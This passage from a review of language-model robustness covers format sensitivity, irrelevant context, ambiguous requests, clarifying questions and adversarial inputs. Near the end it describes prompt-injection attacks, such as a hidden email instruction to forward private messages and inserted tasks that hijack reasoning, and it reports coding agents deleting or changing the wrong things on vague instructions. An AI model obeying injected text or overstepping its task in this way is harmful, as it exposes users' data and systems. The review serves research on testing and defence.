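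Rule-based scoring can work well if the rules are good enough. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used software that simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and its rankings were as stable as the judge model's. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording a judge model's instructions can change its verdicts. In Hua and colleagues' study, however, the judge's verdicts closely matched those of human annotators, and a different judge gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge.

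Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured unreadable answers directly. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times each, in five prompt formats, which gave 140,000 replies. One format asked for the bare answer and another for JSON, a standard data format, while the rest asked for labelled fields, marked blocks or reasoning before the answer. If $A_f$ is accuracy under format $f$ and $P_f$ is the share of replies from which the software could extract an answer, the two indices are

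$$\text{FSI} = \max_f A_f - \min_f A_f, \qquad \text{PSI} = \max_f P_f - \min_f P_f$$

The table gives their averages over the seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | Range of accuracy (FSI) | Range of readable replies (PSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Most of the variation in accuracy is associated with readability. After adjustment for model, benchmark and format, a 10-point fall in the share of readable replies went with a fall of about 8 points in accuracy. For example, when the prompt asked Phi-4 for JSON, 85% of its replies began with a code-block marker that the instructions had ruled out, and the software could extract an answer from only 2.8%. Mehta also capped replies at 24 tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning before an answer, so the cap may itself have made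 some replies unreadable.

Whether a badly formatted answer counts as a failure depends on who or what reads it. A person won't mind a stray marker, but a program that accepts only plain JSON may stop working. Developers of such programs can use constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only tokens that keep the output in the required format, though this doesn't ensure that the content is correct.

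Chance and hidden changes in difficulty can also look like sensitivity. *GSM-Symbolic* replaced the names and numbers in 100 school arithmetic problems and reported that models consistently did worse on the new versions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which made the arithmetic harder. With only 100 base problems, a non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is robust, but these findings weaken the original claim.

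### What remains after better scoring

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the rest, about a quarter overall and nearly half on GPQA, whether the answer was right depended on the template. The models used deterministic decoding, so sampling can't explain the differences. Hua and colleagues regard the agreement as high.

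Average accuracy can therefore hide changes in individual answers, as it did with the TruthfulQA paraphrases. Sadrieh's results are consistent with this. In four models that Sadrieh trained further, about 54% of the variation between phrasings depended on the particular question. A phrasing that helped with one question often hurt with another, so no single phrasing would have been best for every question. However, Sadrieh's main score counts overlapping words, so rigid scoring may explain part of this variation.

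Hua and colleagues are right that much of the sensitivity in benchmark scores comes from poor scoring. This is reassuring for someone who compares models by their average scores, but less so for a user who asks a question once, in whatever words come to mind. Their experiment doesn't settle the dispute over separators, because they didn't vary them.

### A mathematical account of sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain why equivalent prompts produce different outputs. At each layer, a network represents the prompt as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two versions of a prompt, and $y$ the first token of the correct answer. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curve by its tangent, so the change in the output is roughly the slope multiplied by the distance moved:

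$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ lists how quickly the log probability changes with each number in the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side can't be larger in size than the product of two lengths:

$$\|\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)\| \, \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

If the gradient of the log probability has length 0.05 and the hidden states are 2 apart, the log probability should change by at most about 0.1, or roughly a 10% change in the probability. A model would therefore be insensitive to rewording if its hidden states for equivalent prompts were close together.

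Liu and Chu found that in Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the representations of equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of distance and gradient still rose. They contrast this with an image classifier that brought its representations of same-class images closer together through most of its layers. Within each model family, models with a larger product also tended to score as more sensitive on an existing measure. The distances were largest for typing errors, smaller for changes to spacing and punctuation, and smallest for paraphrases.

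The account's expansion omits a remainder term that is negligible only when the hidden states are close together, and the main finding is that they are far apart. The product is therefore not a sound bound. Even a sound upper bound, if large, would not show that the output changes, because the hidden state may move in a direction that hardly affects the answer. The contrast with the image classifier is also unfair. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, which makes any distance above 2 impossible, but evidently did not do the same for the language models. Some of the growth to 70 may simply reflect hidden states that get longer from layer to layer.

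Liu and Chu acknowledge that they used a linear approximation and considered only one token. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, so their account is untested on models of the size most people use. They also report that the prompt template explains more of the variation in a token's score than the question does. A template that raises every token's score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this finding matters less than it seems to.

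### Training on several formats, and voting

If a model has learned to answer mainly in one format, training it on others might help. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) converted 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions, with three paraphrases of each. A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it got at least two of the three paraphrases right. The table shows the results for GLM4-9B, an open model, on questions not seen in training.

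| Training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Extra multiple-choice practice | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| Four formats for the 30% most inconsistent questions | 90.2% | 17.8% |
| Four formats for every question | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The extra multiple-choice practice used as many training examples as the 30% condition, so the gain came from variety of format and not just from more training. Larger models do better even without this training. GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats without it and 31.1% with full training. On an outside benchmark, GLM4-9B improved by about one point or less in each format, so most of the benefit may not carry over to other kinds of question.

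Low scores in the last column don't always reflect a lack of robustness. Recognising an answer among four options is easier than producing it, and the untrained model got 47.7% of the multiple-choice versions right but only 26.6% of the open-ended ones. Guessing can inflate the scores in the other column, because a model that guesses independently on three true-or-false paraphrases will get at least two right half of the time and so appear to have solved the question in that format.

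Sadrieh found that training on several phrasings raised average scores but did not reliably reduce variation across phrasings of the same question. This may be partly because different phrasings push the model's parameters in different directions. For 57% of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the updates cancelled about a fifth of their total size. Keeping only the updates in the majority direction roughly halved the variation in two small models, but it lowered Llama3.2-1B's accuracy and did not work on Llama3.1-8B. The more consistent answers were not always right, and in one example Llama3.2-1B gave the same wrong answer to every phrasing.

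Prompt averaging runs an unchanged model on several phrasings of the same question, once for each phrasing, and combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. If the model is right on seven phrasings out of ten, the vote corrects the other three, but if it is right on only three and gives the same wrong answer to the rest, the vote discards the right answer. The two effects can cancel out, as they did in the TruthfulQA test by Faghih and colleagues.

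### Irrelevant text

Meaningless filler such as "um" hardly affected accuracy in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Irrelevant facts do more harm because a model can mistake them for part of the problem. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents or unrelated chat histories to questions from 11 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document and to 62.5 with an unrelated chat. The unrelated chat lowered its score by less than three points on each of three tests that involve finding facts in documents, but from 74.8 to 40.0 on customer-service tasks for a shop.

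The largest reported drops need careful reading. Lee and colleagues report that random documents cut the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, by 64%. They used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and one of this model's scores fell from 10.2 to 1.7. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell by about a quarter, from 48.5 to 36.2. They also say that random text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of social bias from 94.0% to 60.5%. In their detailed results, that drop came from text written to resemble the question, while random documents lowered the score only to 90.0%.

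On school arithmetic, the stronger models of 2025 were more robust. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added plausible but irrelevant sentences or longer padding to 100 problems, in up to five degrees of severity. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled both well, while the older GPT-4o-mini did not. However, the criterion for failure was lenient, as a model failed only if it fell below 80% of its original accuracy. *BanglaMATH* (2025) gives examples of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 using an irrelevant number in their calculations on school mathematics problems in Bangla, often with a wrong result. Each added detail contained exactly one number and fitted naturally into the story, which probably made it harder to ignore. The language may also have contributed.

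Newer models have since replaced all of these, but a more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant to irrelevant text. Random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 9.0% and that of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash by 7.6%. A model that handles random text well may still fail when an attacker has searched for the most damaging sentence to add.

Lee and colleagues found that changing the prompt gave little protection. Training worked better when it rewarded the model both for the right answer and for identifying the useful information in its reasoning. With random documents present, Qwen3-4B's 11 scores averaged 46.6 before training, 47.7 after training that rewarded only right answers, and 51.0 after training with both rewards.

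## Ambiguous and incomplete requests

A misspelt or reworded question usually still has one right answer, but many requests leave open what the user wants. Sometimes the wording has two meanings. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", which could be a request for a translation or for a flower with that role in the culture. Sometimes the reference is unclear. In a building game studied in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025), one player asks for a tower "on top of the red end" when the red blocks have two ends. Sometimes a requirement is missing, as when a user writes "Book me a flight to Rome" without giving a date.

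The boundary between ambiguous and incomplete requests is loose, but the remedies differ. A model can handle a phrase with two meanings by listing both and answering each, but this doesn't work when a user asks for a flight to Rome without giving a date, because there are too many possible dates to list and only the user knows the right one.

### Why the same answer is the wrong goal

An ambiguous request can have several good responses. Another of Su and Cardie's examples is "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", where the date depends on the country. A good response could ask which country the user means, give the date for each country, or give the American date and state the assumption. These responses have little text in common, so a test that requires answers to match will flag good responses as errors.

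Rewording can also change which reading is more likely, and when it does, it doesn't preserve the meaning. If the user writes "programme" instead of "show", the British date becomes a better guess, and the answer should change.

### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

Su and Cardie tested whether models notice ambiguity and whether they then ask about it. They drew 1,000 questions, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, from AmbigQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions annotated with their possible readings. The ambiguous questions had 4.3 readings on average. Ten models, all now old, first judged whether each question was ambiguous. In a separate run they answered the questions, and a judge model recorded whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie repeated both runs with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The table shows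 results for six of the models, and only the last column is from runs with the passages.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
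| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The models almost never asked clarifying questions, though Su and Cardie had told them to answer directly, which may have discouraged asking. The judge's labels are also somewhat inconsistent. It classed only 92% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as plain answers, yet it recorded no refusals and almost no clarifying questions from that model. Even if the other 8% were all clarifying questions, asking would still be rare.

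The evidence that models recognise ambiguity is weaker. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions, but also 62% of the clear ones. If accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions counts equally, the ten models score between 51% and 62%, and guessing would score 50%. Some of the labels may be wrong, since a determined reader can find a second meaning in almost any short question. Still, the paper's title overstates the knowledge these models showed.

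Retrieved passages made the ten models less likely to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. The average rate of asking fell from 1.2% to 0.4%, probably because a passage containing one plausible answer makes the question look settled. Accuracy on those questions rose from 46% to 55%. Su and Cardie also conclude that the passages widen the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it, but recognition fell too, from 62% to 59% on average, so the gap did not grow in percentage points.

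### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

A model's answers can vary because the request has several readings or because the model doesn't know the answer. A question to the user helps only in the first case. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, estimate the two separately. Let $C$ be a clarification, such as "'This country' refers to the US", added to the question "Who is the president of this country?" The total uncertainty about the answer $Y$ then splits exactly:

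$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_C\,[H(Y \mid x, C)]$$

$H$ is the entropy, the measure of spread used earlier for readings. The mutual information $I$ is the average amount by which learning the clarification reduces the uncertainty about the answer, so it represents ambiguity. The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the reading is fixed. Both can be estimated by sampling:

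1. A language model writes several clarifications, each fixing one reading of the request.
2. The model under test answers the request repeatedly with each clarification attached.
3. The tester computes the entropy of the answers under each clarification and averages the results, which gives the remaining uncertainty.
4. The tester pools all the answers and computes their entropy, which gives the total. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty leaves the part due to ambiguity.

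Suppose there are two equally likely clarifications, the US and France. If the model always names one person for the US and another for France, the pooled entropy is 0.69 and the uncertainty remaining after clarification is zero, so all of the uncertainty comes from ambiguity. If the model instead names each of the two people half the time whichever country is specified, the pooled entropy is still 0.69, but none of it comes from ambiguity, and asking the user to clarify would not reduce it.

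Repeating the original question would not reveal this ambiguity. A model that always assumes the user means the US gives the same answer every time, so the entropy of its answers is zero. Hou and colleagues also tried varying the worked examples in ChatGPT's prompt instead of adding clarifications, but the resulting estimates of ambiguity barely differed between ambiguous and clear questions.

The estimate of ambiguity depends on the clarifications used. It will be too low if they omit a reading that users often intend, and far-fetched readings will raise it. The remaining uncertainty measures how unsure the model is, not whether it is wrong, so a model that confidently names the wrong president for every country would have no remaining uncertainty.

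### When a question is worth its cost

Even a clearly ambiguous request doesn't always justify a question. Suppose a request has two readings with probabilities of 70% and 30%, a wrong answer costs 10, and a question costs the user 1 in time and patience. Guessing the likelier reading costs $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ on average, so asking is better. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, guessing costs only 0.5, and the model should answer. In general, if the likeliest reading has probability $p$, a wrong answer costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, asking is better when

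$$(1 - p)\,L > c$$

With the costs above, the model should ask whenever $p$ is below 90%, assuming the user's reply settles the matter. If only half of replies settle it, asking when the probabilities are 70% and 30% has an expected cost of $1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.5$, still slightly less than the 3 for guessing.

Stating an assumption can be better than asking or guessing silently. If the user can spot and correct a wrong assumption at a loss of 2, an assumption with a 30% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of only 0.6. For an action that nobody can undo, the loss $L$ from a wrong guess may be in the thousands, so even a 1% doubt justifies a question.

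People seem to behave roughly like this. Madge and colleagues examined 100 conversations from Minecraft, a game of building with blocks, in which one player knew the target structure and told another how to build it. The builders asked 182 clarifying questions, typically about missing details such as the colour or orientation of the blocks. But they asked about none of the 16 unclear references to objects. Instead, they placed the blocks and checked afterwards with questions such as "like that?". Guessing is sensible when a block takes a second to remove and the instructor is watching, although it occasionally led to extensive rebuilding.

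Language models given the same conversations showed the opposite tendency. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the 16 unclear references, but none of the models checked its work afterwards as people did. Llama asked more often than Su and Cardie's results would suggest, probably because the prompt told the models that they must include a question if an instruction was unclear. One person judged which questions were relevant, and the numbers are small.

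### Training a model to ask

A model that is allowed to ask clarifying questions may not ask them when they are needed. When Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, let Qwen2.5-7B choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones. Their training method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning: the model makes five attempts at each request, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. In each attempt, the model can ask up to three questions, and GPT-4o answers them as a user who knows the intended meaning. The final answer is rewarded for sharing words with the correct one, and two further rewards concern the questions.

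The first of these, counterfactual information gain, measures whether a question obtained something useful. A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ twice, once with the user's reply $u$ in the conversation and once with it removed:

$$\text{IG} = \log P(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P(y^* \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation up to and including the model's question. The gain is limited to the range from −0.5 to 2 and multiplied by 0.3. In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The trained model asks which period the user means, and the user answers 2019. If this reply raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ and the reward is about 0.42. An untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", and the user repeated the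 request. Such a reply barely changes the probability, so the reward is almost zero.

The other reward concerns when to ask for clarification. The model receives 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets nothing for answering one directly. If a model assigned probability $q$ to a request being ambiguous, this reward alone would favour asking whenever $q$ exceeded one third.

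Li, Wu and Meng removed each reward in turn and tested the 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
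| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus therefore has the largest effect on how often the model asks. It also produces many needless questions. Only about 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so at the rates in the top row, roughly 60% of the model's clarifying questions would go to users whose request was already clear. The method doesn't always have this effect. When the same training started from Gemma-2-9B, the model asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the simulated user was always cooperative.

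CIGAsk also needs training examples already labelled as ambiguous or clear. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) replaces the labels with disagreement among five language models. The models answer the same request, software groups their answers by meaning, and an entropy of at least 0.45 across the groups counts as a sign that the request needs clarification. With natural logarithms, a split of four answers to one has an entropy of 0.50, so one differing answer is enough to reach the threshold. Models can also give different answers to a clear question because some lack the relevant knowledge. Another model therefore checks whether the request is missing information, and if the two signals conflict, a further model makes the decision.

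To choose a question, CLAIM generates three candidates, simulates a reply to each, has the five models answer again and keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. It does this only to build about 10,000 training examples. A single model with 8 billion parameters, trained on these examples, then decides alone whether to ask. It decided correctly on 81.9% of requests in one test set and 65.2% in another. Both results were less than one percentage point better than those of ClariLM, an earlier method that used about 120,000 examples. When training omitted the entropy-based choice of question, the share of questions about the right missing detail fell from 55.2% to 43.1%.

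Both methods reward questions for reducing uncertainty about the answer, which isn't quite what a user needs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, describe an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would yield information but wouldn't help with the choice, whereas asking about an arrival deadline could settle it. CLEAT therefore estimates the value of a question $z$ at a point $h$ in the conversation as

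$$g(h, z) = Q(h, z) - V(h)$$

where $Q$ is the expected success of the task if the agent asks, and $V$ is its expected success if it carries on as it otherwise would. During training, the agent runs the task from the same point several times each way, and the difference in average success is the estimate. A small additional model learns to predict this value, and the agent asks if the prediction is positive. This is the earlier decision rule with measured results in place of assumed costs. But a question counts as costly only if the benchmark charges for it. Where it doesn't, the rule approves any question with the slightest expected benefit.

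With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tested. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative, but several of its other leads were smaller than the variation between training runs. When training used information gain instead of estimated value to choose which questions to try, scores on airline and telecom service tasks fell below those with no guidance.

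One shared test set, IN3, is a weak test of whether models ask needless questions. The published scores imply that nearly nine in ten of its requests need clarification, so a model that always asked would do about as well as CLAIM (87.0%) and better than CLEAT (84.0%). Training CLEAT requires being able to replay a conversation with the same user and goal, which is hard to do with real people.

### Requirements that arrive over several turns

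Users often supply missing details as they go along, and a model's early guess can make its later replies worse. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) uses a simulated user to reveal a complete instruction one piece at a time. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. The right answer is five hours. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours, and that answer remains in the text from which it generates every later reply.

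Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was about 90% when models received the full instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces over several turns. (The abstract gives an average drop of 39%, evidently calculated differently.) The models' best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew much wider. Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily. The scoring was generous, since a model could answer at every turn and needed to be correct only once.

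*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes much of the performance loss to simulated users not objecting when a model makes a wrong assumption. A real person given the answer "three hours" might well reply that snowballs melt. Rewriting the user's input to make the intention explicit recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. But Laban and Hayashi expect losses with real users to be larger than those they measured, because their simulated users always supplied everything needed by the end. Both arguments are reasonable, and only tests with real users could show which effect is larger.

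An agent can avoid the early guess by asking all its questions before it starts work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with 100 programming tasks based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. A model questioned a simulated client and then wrote the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask anything, 49% when it could, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The lowest scores are partly due to strict tests, which require exact input and output formats that a model may be unable to guess.

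GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine recent models, completing 67% of the tasks after asking questions. The instructions told every model to clarify important details, so the results measure how well models ask when told to, rather than how often they would ask unprompted. Even after the client had fully explained a requirement that was initially hidden, models sometimes answered later questions about it incorrectly. This happened for between 2.8% and 6.4% of such requirements, depending on the model.

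### Acting on a guess

An agent with access to a company's computers can delete the wrong files if it guesses wrong, whereas a wrong guess in a conversation only produces a bad answer. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 maintenance tasks, such as removing an old branch of a code repository, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect only a contained test system or a shared one. Five combinations of a model and an agent program carried out the tasks in isolated copies of the systems, without needing approval for individual commands.

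When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the combination. Counting runs in which they did nothing, the share was 27% to 46%. How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When the agents acted, they took the right action and did nothing more in 67.9% of runs where the instruction named a unique target, but in only 8.6% of runs where it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one".

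Agents acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). Under the decision rule above, a larger loss should make an agent ask at much lower levels of doubt. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, so the results don't show how the strongest current models behave.

How often an agent asks questions also depends on the program that runs the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex makes asking an explicit option, and recommend choosing a program that does. But the extra questions did not reduce the number of harmful guesses. The model overstepped in about 33% of runs in Codex and 32% in OpenCode.

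## Inputs chosen by an adversary

A model that handles random typos and paraphrases well may still fail most of the time when an adversary chooses the input. The harm an adversary can do depends on the circumstances, which testers describe in a threat model.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies the adversary's goal, access, permitted changes and budget. The goal might be a wrong answer, an unauthorised action, a needlessly long and expensive response, or an answer the model should have refused to give. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box access, where the adversary knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, from black-box access, where the adversary can only submit inputs and see the results. Those results may include the probabilities of the output tokens or only the output itself.

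The perturbation set contains the changes an attacker is allowed to make, for instance all versions of a question with up to four typos. The attacker's budget limits the number of attempts, the computation or the money. A model that withstands attackers who can send it only ten messages may fail against one who has a copy of its parameters, so a robustness score means little without its threat model.

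### Searching for damaging text

An attack that aims for a wrong answer is a search for the permitted input with the highest loss:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(x', y), \qquad L(x', y) = -\log p(y \mid x')$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, and the loss rises as the model assigns $y$ a lower probability. The worst-case loss defined earlier was 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. That is enough for scoring but not for searching for adversarial inputs, because every failed attempt scores 0, however close it came.

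With images, the search is fairly easy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses a standard test in which each colour value may change by up to 8 of 255 levels. The gradient shows which way to move each value, and it predicts the effect well because the steps are small.

Text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps. An adversary with white-box access can compute a gradient for each token's embedding, but a slightly altered embedding usually matches no token. The search has to jump to a real token, which may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts the effect. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known gradient method makes about 256,000 queries to find a single sequence of that length.

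Simple algorithms fool image classifiers far more reliably than people can, but skilled people often break language models that automated searches could not. When an automated search fails to find text that breaks a language model, that is therefore weak evidence that no such text exists.

### Why random tests miss these failures

Suppose that a question has 50 possible edits, each of which independently causes an error with probability 2%. A tester who tries one edit at random will see an error 2% of the time. An adversary who can try all 50 will succeed with probability

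$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

As in the earlier example with ten variants of each question, the adversary's success rate depends on how the errors are spread across questions. The adversary would succeed on only 2% of questions if the same 2% failed under every edit, but would succeed on all of them if each had exactly one damaging edit. A random test would give the same 2% in both cases, so it can't measure how vulnerable the model is to an adversary who searches for damaging edits.

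Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared random typos with selected ones on GSM8K in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*. They allowed only common slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key, doubling or missing a letter, or adding an extra space. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Clean | 4 random typos | 1 selected typo | 4 selected typos | 8 selected typos |
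|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 39.2 | 38.6 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 26.4 | 22.5 |

In all three models, one selected typo did at least as much harm as four random ones. Gan and colleagues chose the typos for Vicuna-33B by attacking Mistral-7B, so an adversary doesn't need access to the target's parameters if damaging inputs transfer from another model. The worst-case scores are probably lower still, because the search covered only a sample of typos and selected those that made the model more likely to say it couldn't answer, not those that led to a wrong number.

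These models are very old. But random typos also lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, and the most damaging typos do at least as much harm as random ones.

### Distracting sentences

Searches can also find irrelevant sentences that cause wrong answers to many different questions. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) showed that adding one such sentence can significantly lower accuracy on school arithmetic. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead a model on any mathematics problem. To save money, they searched with DeepSeek V3 and then tested the sentences they found on DeepSeek R1, a slower reasoning model.

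The search made V3 fail on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had originally solved, and R1 also appeared to fail on 114 of the altered problems. Rajeev and colleagues checked these 114 by hand and found that only 60% had kept their original meaning. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 genuine failures. A search for errors also tends to find flaws in the test, because an alteration that changes the right answer counts as a success. Human checking therefore matters even more here than with random paraphrases.

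Rajeev and colleagues then added three reusable sentences to 225 new problems. One gave general financial advice, one was a piece of trivia about cats, and one suggested a wrong number as the answer. They report that R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and that the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

These increases may be largely an artefact, because the higher figures include every problem where any of the three sentences led to an error. If the chance of an error in a single ordinary run is 1.5%, three such runs would include at least one error 4.4% of the time. The results for individual sentences are more informative. The suggested number doubled R1's error rate, the financial advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the trivia had no effect. According to the abstract, however, the trivia more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

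Distraction can also waste computation without causing an error. With the added sentences, 16% of R1's responses and 33% of the smaller model's became more than twice as long, although response lengths vary somewhat by chance.

### Attacks on stated confidence

Some systems ask a model to state its confidence so that people can check doubtful answers. An adversary might target this number instead of the answer. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, describe the attack as a constrained search:

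$$\min_{x'} C(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{sim}(x, x') > \tau$$

$C$ is the stated confidence, sim measures similarity in meaning, and $\tau$ is the lowest similarity allowed. The constraint defines the perturbation set. Obadinma and Zhu made small changes, such as typos and synonyms, to medical, legal and general questions. These attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%. They also often changed the answers, and in the most extreme setting they changed every answer that had been correct. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried had no effect or made the problem worse.

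Most of the tests used deterministic decoding, so the adversary wasn't simply picking the lowest of several randomly varying confidence scores. But some of the lost confidence may be appropriate. A synonym that replaces a technical term can make a question harder, as in the example about Maslow's theory, and a good model should then be less sure. The attacks also only lowered confidence. That could overwhelm the people who check doubtful answers, but high confidence in a wrong answer would be more dangerous. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with further checks on larger models, and all of these models are now old.

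### Prompt injection

Inserted text can do much more harm if it contains instructions, as it does in prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward private messages. When a user asks an agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and may follow them. The adversary can send the same email to a thousand people, and any agent that can both read private data and take actions is at risk.

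In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) inserted competing tasks into prompts, such as logic puzzles and programming problems, with instructions to do them. On a corrected part of MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 89.2% to below 1% with every inserted task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another old model, fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%. Simple injections without a demanding task also brought R1 below 1% on these questions, so its tendency to follow instructions is enough to explain the result, though Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to hijacked reasoning. The demanding task mattered more on an instruction-following test, where simple injections lowered R1's score from 88.0% to 47.7% and programming problems lowered it to 8.1%.

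Some models followed the inserted instruction in their reasoning but gave no sign of it in the final answer, so a tester who reads only the answers would mistake the effect for an ordinary error.

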